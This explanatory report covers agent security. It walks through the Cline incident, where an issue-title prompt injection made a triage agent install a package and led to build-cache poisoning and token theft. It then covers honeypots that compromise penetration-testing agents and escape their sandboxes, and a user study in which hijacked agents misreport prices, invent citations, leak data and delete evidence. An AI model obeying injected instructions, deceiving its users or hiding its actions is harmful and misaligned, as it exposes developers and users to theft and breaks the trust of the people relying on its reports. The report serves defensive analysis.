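The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, beside the maintainers' instructions. An attacker could therefore write a title that presented installing a helper program as a necessary step before triage. Khan tried this in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Claude account, and reports that Claude "happily executed the payload in all test attempts". He does not say how many attempts he made.

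The agent could carry out the request because it had a shell. Coding agents routinely install packages, so the request would not have looked strange. npm runs a package's installation script automatically, before the model can inspect it. The package could also appear to come from Cline because, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, GitHub makes a change in somebody's personal copy of a project available through the original project's address.

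At this point the attacker's code would be running on the temporary machine that GitHub provides for the triage workflow. That machine had no credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a build cache with a workflow that did. A build cache stores files, mostly dependencies, so that a project doesn't have to download them for every build. GitHub allowed any workflow on a project's main branch to read and write this cache, even if the workflow had no use for it. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published experimental versions, took some of its dependencies from the cache.

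The attacker could not overwrite the cached files, because GitHub does not allow changes to an entry once a workflow has saved it. But when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries. It used to do this once a day. From 20 November 2025 it did so immediately, so an attacker could fill the cache with junk, force out the genuine dependencies and save altered ones in their place during a single run of the triage agent. Khan had described the general technique, called cache poisoning, in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), where he showed that an attacker can use the cache to move from one workflow to another.

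The nightly release started at about 2 a.m. UTC. If it loaded the altered dependencies, the attacker's code would have access to Cline's publishing tokens. These tokens were meant for experimental versions, but they could also publish the regular ones. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, two stores for editor extensions, issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a particular extension, and Cline published both versions under one identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions. The regular release workflow did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that this workflow required a maintainer's approval. Neither precaution would stop someone who had taken a token with the same publishing rights from the nightly workflow.

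With the npm token, the attacker could publish from any computer. Cline had already set up a safer method called trusted publishing, in which the project's build workflow gets a short-lived credential for each release and npm attaches a record of where the package was built. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) concludes from the registry's data that the maintainers had also left token-based publishing enabled. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting token-based publishing.

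### What version 2.3.0 did

The unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The publisher had changed the version number and added an instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline compared every file with the previous release and found its own program unchanged. The release did not affect the editor extensions, which most of Cline's users have.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that earlier versions had come from the build workflow with a record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary user account without one. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. Deprecation warns people not to use a version but does not delete it, and Plate found that the file could still be downloaded.

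StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, which is close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate reports 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to the attack, or roughly 4,650 per eight hours. Many npm downloads come from automated systems, so the number of developers who received OpenClaw was probably lower. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft's threat researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

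The investigators disagree about how dangerous this was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with access to the user's files and terminal, which would give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate found that the release installed OpenClaw but did not install or start that service, so no agent was running for an attacker to command. Plate's finding is the better guide to what happened, since Likhith describes how OpenClaw normally works.

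Plate thinks the attack looks more like a prank than a serious attempt at harm, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* interprets it as a demonstration. Still, the choice of OpenClaw worried some researchers. Yuval Zacharia, quoted by Snyk, argues that an attacker who could send prompts to such an agent would not need to write any malware. There is no evidence that the publisher tried to send such prompts.

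### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Cline had almost seven weeks to prevent the release. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to one of its developers on 8 January, after another researcher had tried to reach the team on Discord, and sent the chief executive a message on X on 18 January. Nobody replied. He emailed a last time on 7 February and received only a ticket number.

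Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handled publishing credentials, and began rotating those credentials. Rotation means issuing new tokens and revoking the old ones, so a stolen copy stops working.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline, and he forwarded it to the company. On 11 February Cline assured him that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that "any previously issued tokens are revoked and no longer valid". It had also checked its past releases and found no unauthorised ones.

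The assurance was wrong about npm. Cline had deleted the wrong token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Snyk's timeline lists a second credential rotation on 11 February, while Cline's later accounts mention only the attempt on 9 February. In either case, nobody seems to have tried the old token to see if it still worked.

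The anonymous email should have prompted such a test, because its sender had named npm specifically. Khan had also warned Cline that some of the credentials might still be valid. After the release, Cline wrote to Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully instead of treating the rotation as complete.

When Cline rotates a credential, its staff must now check the credential itself, for instance by confirming that the old one no longer works. Cline has also closed the older publishing method on npm, so no long-lived npm token remains to steal. It decided not to repair the triage agent. Any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

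The successful part of the rotation probably prevented a much worse attack. On 9 February, Cline revoked the tokens for its editor extensions, which the same path had exposed. The extensions have passed five million installs and can update automatically, so anyone who stole the tokens around the end of January could have sent hostile code to a very large number of developers for more than a week. Cline later compared every extension version from the period with its build records and found nothing unauthorised.

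### How the publisher got the token

The flaw is well established, since Cline confirmed it and Khan reproduced the first part of the attack, showing that an issue title could make Claude run a stranger's code. For the rest of the attack, he relied on Cline's workflow files and his experience using the same cache technique against other projects.

Someone seems to have tried the attack on Cline itself. Khan monitored Cline's build records after his report and found strange failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a public cache-poisoning tool he had written. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, but he could not tell whether they had got in through the triage agent.

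Michael Bargury found an earlier trace in a deleted issue from Cline's repository, which his *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) recovers from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own, with one letter changed, opened the issue on 28 January at 03:51 UTC. The title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package that the account controlled. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error", and over the next few days it opened and closed several more.

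This was 12 days before Khan published anything. However, he had tested the attack in a public copy of the repository, and the hostile title closely resembled the ones he had tried there. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Khan had used a copy to avoid touching Cline's real systems, but it apparently revealed the flaw while his reports went unanswered. Khan has denied that the account was his.

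Bargury has "high" confidence that the account's owner stole the credentials and later published version 2.3.0, but his evidence does not support that much confidence. He investigated with an AI agent, and a table in the *Claude Code transcript* (2026) of that work lists the claim that this account published the package as "low" confidence, because no direct evidence linked the two. The transcript leaves open whether a third person had obtained the stolen tokens, and Bargury's published report adds no evidence that would settle this.

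He also dates the theft to the minute the account opened the issue. That is too early if the attacker used the build cache. The nightly release for 28 January would have started almost two hours before the issue appeared, so the token could not have leaked this way until the following night.

The motive of whoever used the account is also uncertain. Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug hunter, because it had recently been used to probe a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless payload fits his explanation, and the anonymous email to Khan might too, though nobody has identified its sender. But a bug hunter would normally report a flaw rather than publish an unauthorised package.

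Other accounts differ in how cautiously they treat the connection. The Hacker News first describes the culprit as unknown, then states that Khan's path is "exactly what happened". Snyk also states as fact that the flaw was exploited. SafeDep points out that nobody has publicly confirmed the method of theft, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes it as reported. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker "could" have done with the agent and the cache, then describes a third party's use of the token without stating how that party got it.

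Khan's path is still the most likely explanation. The hostile issue, the failures in the nightly release and the use of a token from that release happened in the expected order, and these accounts contain no alternative explanation. The publisher's identity is much less certain than the route.

Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), covers the unauthorised package, the times involved and how to remove OpenClaw. It doesn't mention the triage agent or the prompt injection, and it rates the severity as low. Bargury objects that a breach of this kind is as serious as it gets. The low rating is reasonable for what users received, which is what they needed to know that day, but it understates the flaw, which could have let an attacker publish anything under Cline's name.

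### Which of the four stages occurred

In Khan's copy of the repository, Claude started to pursue an objective from the issue title, which was clearly a goal hijack. In Cline's own repository, the 28 January issue proves that someone attempted one, and the later failures suggest that it probably succeeded. The title included an instruction for the agent to continue its triage afterwards, much as Copilot still answered the employee's question in EchoLeak.

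Tool misuse is as certain as the goal hijack, because a hijacked agent would have used its shell to install the attacker's package. As in agentjacking, the harm came from what the agent installed.

Supply-chain code execution is the only stage that certainly happened outside a test. When developers installed Cline from its official source, an instruction that Cline had not written ran on their computers. The same stage had probably already occurred inside Cline's build system, when the nightly release loaded altered dependencies from a cache that the maintainers trusted. Anyone with the token could publish the package without using AI.

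The four stages don't cover how the attack got from the triage agent to the published package. The attacker moved through the cache and stole a credential. These are ordinary steps in an intrusion, and some other staged models list them separately.

Human-agent trust exploitation did not occur. Users trusted a software update from a publisher they knew, and no agent recommended the update or asked anyone to approve it. Cline's staff were also misled by npm's list of tokens, but that was an ordinary web page.

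### AI agents in other build systems

Many other projects have agents that strangers can influence. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 workflows that use AI components. The researchers built a tool that traces text from issues, comments and pull requests through a workflow to check whether it can reach an agent or influence a later command. The tool reported 519 possible flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable, including 343 that were previously unknown. They prioritised 187 when contacting maintainers but had received only 26 responses by the time of writing, so Khan's difficulty in getting a reply from Cline was not unusual.

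They also looked at 1,033 of the reusable components that developers use to build such workflows. Only 21 had a setting to control who could start the AI. Even where the setting exists, a project can let anyone start the AI, as Cline did. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI had done the same in a workflow it used to label issues for Codex, its coding agent.

In that workflow, the model read the issue and returned a list of labels, which an ordinary script then applied. If a script like this uses the model's output without checking it, an attacker who influences that output can influence the script, even if the model has no shell or other tools.

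Newer models offer some protection. *GitInject* ran real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories and attacked them with hostile text. Six of the nine models tested, including all three Claude models, resisted every attack that arrived in the text of an issue or pull request. Attacks through instruction files such as AGENTS.md worked on seven of the nine.

These results seem to conflict with Khan's, since Claude obeyed his issue titles every time. He used Claude Opus 4.5, which *GitInject* did not test, but two other Claude models of the same generation resisted. The type of request may explain the difference. One example in *GitInject* is a request to print stored credentials in a public comment, which looks suspicious. Khan requested a routine installation, which fits Brodt and colleagues' point about requests that a model would carry out anyway.

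The small number of attempts may also matter. *GitInject* ran each attack five times, and calculates that five failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 43% per attempt.

Testing the model in isolation can also miss the most serious problems. The same researchers took 14 attacks that had worked in real workflows and tried them in three established benchmarks that imitate an agent's tools. One benchmark detected four of the attacks, and the other two detected none. The simulated tools lacked details of a real build machine, such as a credential that GitHub's standard setup leaves in a file. A simulation without a shared build cache would presumably have missed Cline's main weakness too.

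An attacker does not need an agent to poison a build cache. In May 2026 an attacker opened a pull request against TanStack Router, a popular web development library. According to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, a workflow automatically ran the attacker's code and let it write to the shared cache. The release process later loaded the poisoned files, and the attacker stole a GitHub token. Cline's triage agent made the attack on Cline easier to start, because the attacker only needed to put a sentence in an issue title.

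On 26 June 2026, more than two years after Khan first described the technique, GitHub restricted the cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that workflows can no longer write to the main branch's cache if someone without write access to the project can start them. GitHub's examples are comments and pull requests, but opening an issue also fits that description. The change should stop an attacker from using a triage agent to reach the release process through the cache. It does not protect credentials that a project gives the agent directly.

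## Security-testing agents attacked by the systems they test

Unlike Cline's triage agent, which hardly needed its shell, security-testing agents need one because their job is to run commands against systems they cannot trust. Companies pay for penetration tests, in which somebody with permission tries to break into their systems and reports the weaknesses. Agents now do much of this work. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (June 2026) examined what happens to 12 such tools when the system under test attacks back. With eight of them, the researchers took control of the tester's computer.

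In this controlled study, the researchers attacked their own installations. The study is relevant to the kill chain mainly because the agents ran hostile code even though nobody had planted instructions for them to follow.

### Why testing agents are exposed

Most safeguards for language models were designed for chatbots. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) points out that these safeguards assume a supervising human, trusted input and text-only output. A testing agent works through many steps unsupervised, reads material from systems that an attacker may control, and turns the model's output directly into commands.

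A tester may meet a hostile system because, for example, an intruder reached the client's network first or the client set up a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders so that defenders can study or delay them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, trace honeypots for AI agents to late 2024, when two groups independently used planted instructions to expose attacking agents or disrupt their work. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, went further and got an attacking agent to run untrusted code, which could give the defender access to the attacker's systems. Pasquini and colleagues regard this as hacking back, and therefore unsuitable for general use. These traps can also catch a hired tester's agent, because it does much the same things as a criminal's.

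The tools in the June study have two main parts. The orchestrator holds the model and decides what to do, and the worker carries out the commands. The worker usually runs in an isolated container, but some standard testing programs need low-level network access that containers do not normally allow, for instance to identify a machine's operating system from its replies. Developers therefore give the worker extra privileges, which weaken the isolation. Some give it every privilege, for convenience.

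### 180 runs against three decoys

The 12 tools are open-source. The most popular, STRIX, had nearly 26,000 stars on GitHub in June 2026, and the least popular, DarkMoon, had 379. For the largest experiment, the researchers rebuilt the instructions and main tool interfaces of ten of them in a common framework. They left out the other two, Artemis and nebula, because they could not reproduce them faithfully.

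They ran each of the ten with six leading models, three proprietary (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three with open weights (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested each combination once against each of three honeypots, for 180 runs in total. The agent had to carry out a full penetration test of the honeypot. A run ended when the agent ran the hostile program, declared the test complete or reached 70 turns.

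Each honeypot offered a program that seemed necessary to get further into the system. One looked like a tool for opening encrypted password files. The agent had to decide to download the program and then to run it on its own side, and the researchers relied on the setting to make both decisions look sensible.

The agents executed the hostile program in 176 of the 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, three with Gemini and one with GPT-5.5, the model refused to begin the penetration test. Every agent that started the test found, downloaded, inspected and executed the program, even though the researchers had told the agents that the environment was untrusted.

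The inspection failed because the program contained nothing that looked malicious. It did what its documentation described, but the researchers had built in the kind of programming error that honest developers make, and data supplied with the program exploited it. An agent that ran the program just to see what it did would also trigger the attack. The output looked normal, so the agent had no reason to suspect a problem.

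The 180 runs used only three traps, which the researchers had refined. Several tools and models were vulnerable to these well-made traps, but a less skilled attacker might succeed much less often. The researchers ran each combination only once, which is too few runs to rank the tools.

Agents might avoid some decoys if they are told what to look for. *Rouxii* (2026) tested agents with and without a prompt that explained the telltale signs of a honeypot. They recognised honeypots 97% of the time with the prompt and 19% without it. The signs were present in both cases, so the agents without the prompt had evidently seen them but not realised what they meant. This suggests that specific clues help more than the general warning in the June study. However, *Rouxii* used widely deployed honeypots with known signs, and a custom-built honeypot may not have any.

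### From the worker to the operator's computer

Running the program gives the attacker control of the worker, the first stage of the study's own kill chain. The attacker then tries to reach the orchestrator, keep access between sessions and finally escape the sandbox, the agent's isolated environment. A successful escape gives the attacker control of the host, the operator's computer, where they can run any code.

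For these later stages, the researchers examined the 12 tools themselves. The figures below are the number of tools with at least one working route to each outcome, not success rates over repeated attempts.

| Outcome for the attacker | Tools affected, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Use the worker for any purpose, despite the tool's restrictions | 12 |
| Steal secrets | 11 |
| Keep access by changing the tool's code or settings | 10 |
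| Gain some access to the host | 10 |
| Run any code on the host | 8 |

The first outcome could be serious for the operator, because an attacker could direct the worker at a government website, for example, and the traffic would come from the operator's address. Seven of the tools had restrictions meant to prevent this kind of misuse. One of them, RedAmon, had a list of about 150 sensitive domains that its agent must not contact. None of the restrictions worked, because the tools applied them only to commands the model proposed, and the attacker's code could bypass the model once it was running in the worker. The operator would see nothing unusual in the tool's interface and would have to check the container's raw logs to discover the attack.

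The secrets include keys to paid AI services and the results of earlier tests. The test results may be more valuable to a thief, since they can contain a client's passwords and weaknesses the client has not yet fixed. The worker needs none of these secrets, but many of the tools keep it in the same container as the orchestrator. RedAmon separates the two but gave both the same internal key, which opened every user's stored conversations.

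The study distinguishes two kinds of persistence. In hard persistence, the attacker changes the program's code or settings, so the hostile code runs again whatever the model does. The figure of ten tools refers to this kind. In soft persistence, the attacker leaves instructions in the agent's memory or skills, and the attack works only if the model later follows them, as with the planted AGENTS.md files. An attacker who controlled RedAmon's worker could add a skill that the agent would load in every later session. Restarting the tool would not remove the skill, because RedAmon stores skills in a database outside the container.

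Three tools, METATRON, nebula and xalgorix, had no sandbox. As soon as the agent in one of these tools runs a hostile program, the attacker controls the operator's computer and does not need the remaining stages. In other tools the attacker escaped through the extra privileges, or through an orchestrator that ran directly on the host and accepted commands from the worker without checking who sent them. PentAGI's standard configuration gave its container control over the software that manages containers on the host, so anyone who followed the quick-start guide had this weakness.

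### Hostile code without a goal hijack

The planted error report in agentjacking recommended a package, and the issue title in the Cline attack told the agent to install one. The honeypots in the June study contained no such request. Pasquini and Bazyli write in *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, slides on the same line of research, "You don't need a prompt injection when you have a good story." The agent in the study had orders to break into the server, and the program looked like the way to do it.

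The agent never adopted the attacker's objective, so the attack did not begin with a goal hijack as the first stage defines it. A honeypot that leads an agent to a particular program could still count under the wider rule in *The Agent Incident Registry*, because it redirects the agent's path. But under that rule almost any successful deception of an agent is a goal hijack, which makes the claim that every chain begins with one true by definition. Lakera's version, in which a breach starts with a change in the agent's beliefs, fits this study better, because the agent was wrong about whether a program was safe, although it was right about whose orders it was following.

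This distinction affects which defences can work. A filter that searches incoming text for hidden instructions would find none in these honeypots. Training a model to prioritise the user's request over text from tools would not help either, because that request leads the agent to the program. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could make this mistake.

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check other people's code for security problems. Prompt injection led the agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. AI Now blames current models' inability to tell untrusted data from safe instructions, and advises against using agents for cyber defence at all. This explanation fits its experiment, but fixing the flaw would leave the attack route in the June study open.

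The researchers turned to this method partly because they found that explicit injections now mostly fail against the best models. However, NIST reports on a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and found at least one attack that worked against every leading model included. Defenders therefore have to plan for both methods.

The other stages only partly fit the study. The agent used its shell for a test the operator had requested, so this is a weak case of tool misuse. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) separates attacks on the instructions an agent reads from hostile code that runs outside the context window, where the model sees only the output. The honeypots belong in the second group, as does OWASP's entry for unexpected code execution. Supply-chain code execution normally depends on a component the victim already trusts, but here the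 program came from a server the agent knew to be untrusted, and the agent accepted it after inspecting it. Human-agent trust exploitation did not occur in the 180 runs, but the researchers warn that it could follow, because an attacker who controls the worker can hide code in the files it produces for the operator, who may then open them on the host.

### The proposed design and the developers' response

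The researchers do not expect anyone to stop agents from being fooled in this way. They advise developers to assume that an attacker will control the worker, and to design the tool so that the attacker gains as little as possible. The worker should hold no secrets, have few privileges and start afresh for each test. It should be on a separate network from the orchestrator and share no folders with it. Files should pass between them through a single channel, where a program or a person can check them.

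The few programs that need low-level network access would run in separate containers. The model could use them only through a narrow set of options and could not run arbitrary commands there. All traffic would leave through a proxy outside the worker, which would block any address not on the operator's list. Unlike the restrictions in the existing tools, the proxy's filter would apply to whatever the worker actually sends, including traffic from the attacker's code.

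Under this design, an attacker could still misuse the worker against any address the operator permits. Poisoned memory is an even harder problem to solve, because an agent may write to its memory too often for a person to approve each entry. The researchers suggest carrying over as little memory as possible between tests.

Public vulnerability records have since listed two sandbox flaws in PentAGI, the second most popular of the 12 tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026), a July record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a flaw in the part of PentAGI that manages containers. A submitted fix was waiting for the maintainers to accept it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026) followed in August for the second flaw, and states that the vendor did not respond to an early warning. On 1 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026), a page from a commercial tracking service, listed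 no fixed version and no known use by attackers. Neither INCIBE record mentions the June study, so other researchers may have reported the flaws.

### How far the results apply to business agents

The 97.8% figure covers agents that somebody had already pointed at a hostile server, so it doesn't measure how often a business agent would come across one. Testing agents also have an unusual reason to run what they find, since collecting passwords and trying unfamiliar programs is ordinary work for them. Pasquini and Bazyli acknowledge that telling "hacking the target" from "hacking you" is harder in security testing than in other settings. An agent that processes invoices has much less reason to run a program from a stranger's server, and the meeting assistant, which has only a mailbox and a calendar, cannot run one.

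Coding agents are the closest business equivalent, because they download and run other people's software every day. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes test tasks in which a user asks an agent to open a project folder and set up the software by following its README. One of the scripts named in the README steals access keys while appearing to verify packages. The user's request is ordinary and harmless, but an agent that runs the script without reading it lets it steal the keys. Unlike the honeypots, these projects contain written instructions, but the user has asked the agent to follow them.

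The later stages depend even more on how a particular agent is installed. Few business agents need the low-level network access that weakened the testing tools' containers. But a coding agent that runs directly on an employee's computer, under the employee's account, resembles the three tools without a sandbox. A single hostile program could give an attacker access to everything that employee can reach.

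## The HAT-Lab experiment: do people notice that their agent is compromised?

In most of the attacks described so far, nobody had to approve anything the hijacked agent proposed. We can therefore learn little from them about human-agent trust exploitation, the fourth stage of the kill chain, which depends on how a person responds to a trusted agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by giving 303 people realistic tasks and agents that the researchers had compromised, then asking whether anything had seemed unusual. The participants did not notice most of the attacks.

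The researchers call this kind of attack agent-mediated deception. An attacker manipulates the agent, and the agent then misleads the person it works for. They contrast it with phishing, where an unexpected message gives the victim some reason to be wary. People who have given an agent a task are waiting for its answer and mostly want to know whether the work is done.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

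The researchers built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with a working webmail program, realistic CVs and a complete code project. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. About nine in ten had a university degree, 39% worked in IT or another technical job, and half used AI every day.

Each participant completed three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Five attacks targeted the agent's perception, three its memory, and one its use of tools.

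| Task | Target | What the compromised agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write cover letters | Perception | Used an odd spelling because of hidden text in a job advert |
| Choose a candidate | Perception | Overrated one applicant because of hidden text in a CV |
| Write a medical report | Perception | Reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient without severe depression |
| Assess a candidate's code | Perception | Misjudged the code because of a comment inside it |
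| Answer a question from the web | Perception | Stopped searching and invented its citations |
| Recommend a software library | Memory | Recommended a malicious package named in a poisoned guide |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Memory | Put private health information in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Memory | Sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence |
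| Compare transport options | Action | Overstated the fare of one company |

Some of these categories are debatable. The email attack begins with a hostile message in the inbox, so it is also an indirect prompt injection. The appointment task needs no attacker, because the agent leaked the information by failing to keep two tasks apart.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded in 98.9% of preliminary tests with that model. Newer models might resist more of the attacks, but this matters little for an experiment about what people notice once an attack has worked.

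### The transport task from the participant's side

A participant first answers questions about her attitude to AI and watches a short tutorial that encourages her to concentrate on the work. She then has to choose the best way to make a journey. Her agent can use a tool from QuickRide, a ride company. As in the tool-poisoning attacks on MCP users, the tool's description contains a hidden instruction, which makes the agent add ten dollars to the fare of a competitor, MetroHail.

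Suppose the real fares are $35 for MetroHail and $40 for QuickRide. The agent reports MetroHail's fare as $45 and QuickRide's correctly, then recommends QuickRide. Both prices are plausible and the recommendation follows from them, so the participant chooses QuickRide. To discover the error, she would have had to get MetroHail's fare from another source, which is the work she gave the agent to do.

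She later fills in a questionnaire about how much she trusted the agent's answer and whether she noticed anything unusual or questionable. If she answers "yes" or "unsure" to the second question, she has to describe what it was.

### How many people noticed

The two headline results come from this questionnaire. The perception rate, 8.6%, counts everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure". The accurate identification rate, 2.7%, counts only those who also described correctly how the attack worked. The participant would count towards the perception rate if she wrote that the fares looked odd, but towards the identification rate only if she explained that something had made the agent distort the competitor's price.

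The perception rate may overstate how many people detected the attacks, because it includes anyone with a vague doubt about the output. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often people report something odd about an agent that is working properly. The identification rate may understate detection, because an employee does not have to understand an attack to stop it. A suspicion strong enough to make her check MetroHail's fare would be enough.

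Both figures apply to participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start. Across all participants, including those who saw stronger warnings, the perception rate was 14.1%. The paper presents these rates as shares of participants, but they are probably shares of completed tasks, because Li and colleagues also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. The 14.1% rate would be consistent with that count if each participant had three chances to notice an attack and most of the 85 noticed only one.

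Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems in AI output, but their perception rate was 8.0%, against 8.9% for the others. The researchers call this an "illusion of preparedness". However, the confidence question covered errors and unexpected behaviour in general, and someone good at spotting a wrong date could still miss a manipulated price.

With only the disclaimer, the perception rate was 6.3% for the cover letters, 7.9% for the transport task, 9.3% for the email task and 9.8% for the web search. These rates are surprisingly close, given that participants could see the odd spelling but the email agent had deleted the evidence. Some of the "yes" and "unsure" answers may therefore reflect a general unease about AI.

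The medical task had a perception rate of 7.3%, although participants rated its attack the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues conclude that people know which tasks are risky but do not act on that knowledge. For the cover letters, however, they described the manipulation before asking participants how serious it was. If they collected all the ratings this way, their conclusion does not follow, because the ratings only show that people took the attack seriously once they had heard about it.

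### Did technical experts do worse?

IT and coding professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants, whichever warning they saw. With the disclaimer alone, their perception rate was 6.8%, against 9.6% for the others. None of them noticed anything wrong when the agent recommended the malicious package, while 8.1% of the others did. The researchers call this the expert's paradox. They suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work and assume that the process behind it is sound.

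The evidence for this is weak. The overall gaps are only three or four percentage points, and the researchers report no test of whether gaps that size could be due to chance. They also assigned the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the experts probably faced a different mix of attacks from the other participants.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the opposite pattern when 36 people used a coding agent whose Python code sometimes had a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Only seven people were advanced and six were beginners, so these percentages are rough. Both results could be right, because programming skill helps someone find a fault in the code itself but may not help much when the code looks fine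 and the problem is a package recommendation from a poisoned guide.

### Six ways to miss an attack

From participants' comments and behaviour, Li and colleagues derive six cognitive failure modes:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate so hard on the task that they miss signs of danger.
- Partial verification: they check the first few results and trust the rest. One student "only checked the first few things if they matched".
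- Utility override: the agent is so useful that they set their security concerns aside.
- Transparency preference: they take a security warning as a sign of a well-made system and trust it more.
- Algorithmic adherence: they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- Vigilance degradation: good experiences make them less careful over time.

The researchers believe these patterns reinforce one another, starting with delight at the agent's usefulness and ending with complete reliance on it. They support this with remarks from different people in a single session, so the sequence is still a hypothesis. They acknowledge that tracking how trust changes would take weeks or months.

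They also argue that a sceptical "security mindset" protects people better than technical knowledge. Participants who trusted the agent's output less during a task had a perception rate of 23.2%, against 7.0% for those who trusted it more. But the researchers measured this trust after the task, and people who notice a strange result will trust it less. The evidence about trust before the experiment is mixed. People who perceived an attack had started with slightly lower trust on average, but in another analysis in the same paper, initial trust made no difference. Past problems with AI are a more consistent predictor. The perception rate was 9.5% among participants who had experienced or heard of such problems, or were unsure whether they had, and 5.0% among those who had not.

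### Which warnings helped

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The weakest was the disclaimer at the start, which only 24% remembered noticing. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every answer. The third was an alert that interrupted the work and required a response when the agent's output was suspicious.

People reported something unusual in 8.6% of tasks with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and only 25% with the alert, the strongest warning. Accurate identification rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert.

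The alert helped most where the answer was easy to check. It raised the perception rate from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search. The rate reached only 15% for each of the transport and email tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can reread a letter in a minute, but after an alert about a travel comparison, she still has to look up the true fares.

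The comparison between warnings needs some caution. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people each, but it also gives group sizes of 183, 60 and 60, and only those sizes produce the overall rate of 14.1%. Random assignment to equal groups would be very unlikely to result in such an uneven split. The experiment also had no attack-free tasks, so it could not show whether people would learn to ignore the alert after repeated false alarms.

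Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who received alerts, those who missed the attacks also rated the session as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5 on average) than those who noticed one (3.96). The researchers interpret the high ratings as a sign that users value such interruptions. But a warning that reassures people without helping them find the attack may leave them worse off.

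The paper's most hopeful result, as given in the abstract, is that over 90% of users who perceived risks reported more caution afterwards, but the introduction gives that figure for "deceived users". The detailed results support the abstract's version, and only for people who perceived an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert. The figure is weak evidence for the training simulator that the researchers propose, because it covers fewer than 85 people, all of whom had already noticed something wrong, and they were stating an intention at the end of a study about deception.

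### Automation bias and approval fatigue

HAT-Lab tested whether people notice that something is wrong, not whether they authorise a harmful request. In the email task, for example, the agent sent the personal information without asking, so *The Agent Incident Registry* would not count this as human-agent trust exploitation.

People might be more careful with an approval request than with a finished answer, because the request interrupts their work and names a particular action, but research on automation gives some reason to doubt this. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. According to the research that Dissanayake and colleagues review, people monitor a system less when it is usually reliable, and they lose some of the practice they would need to step in when it fails.

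Their own experiment fits this account. Participants left 43 of the 71 hidden defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they were highly confident in their solution. Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 where a correct task came in between.

Frequent requests can also lead to approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. People may not notice or admit such habits, so the last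 two shares could be higher. Most said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

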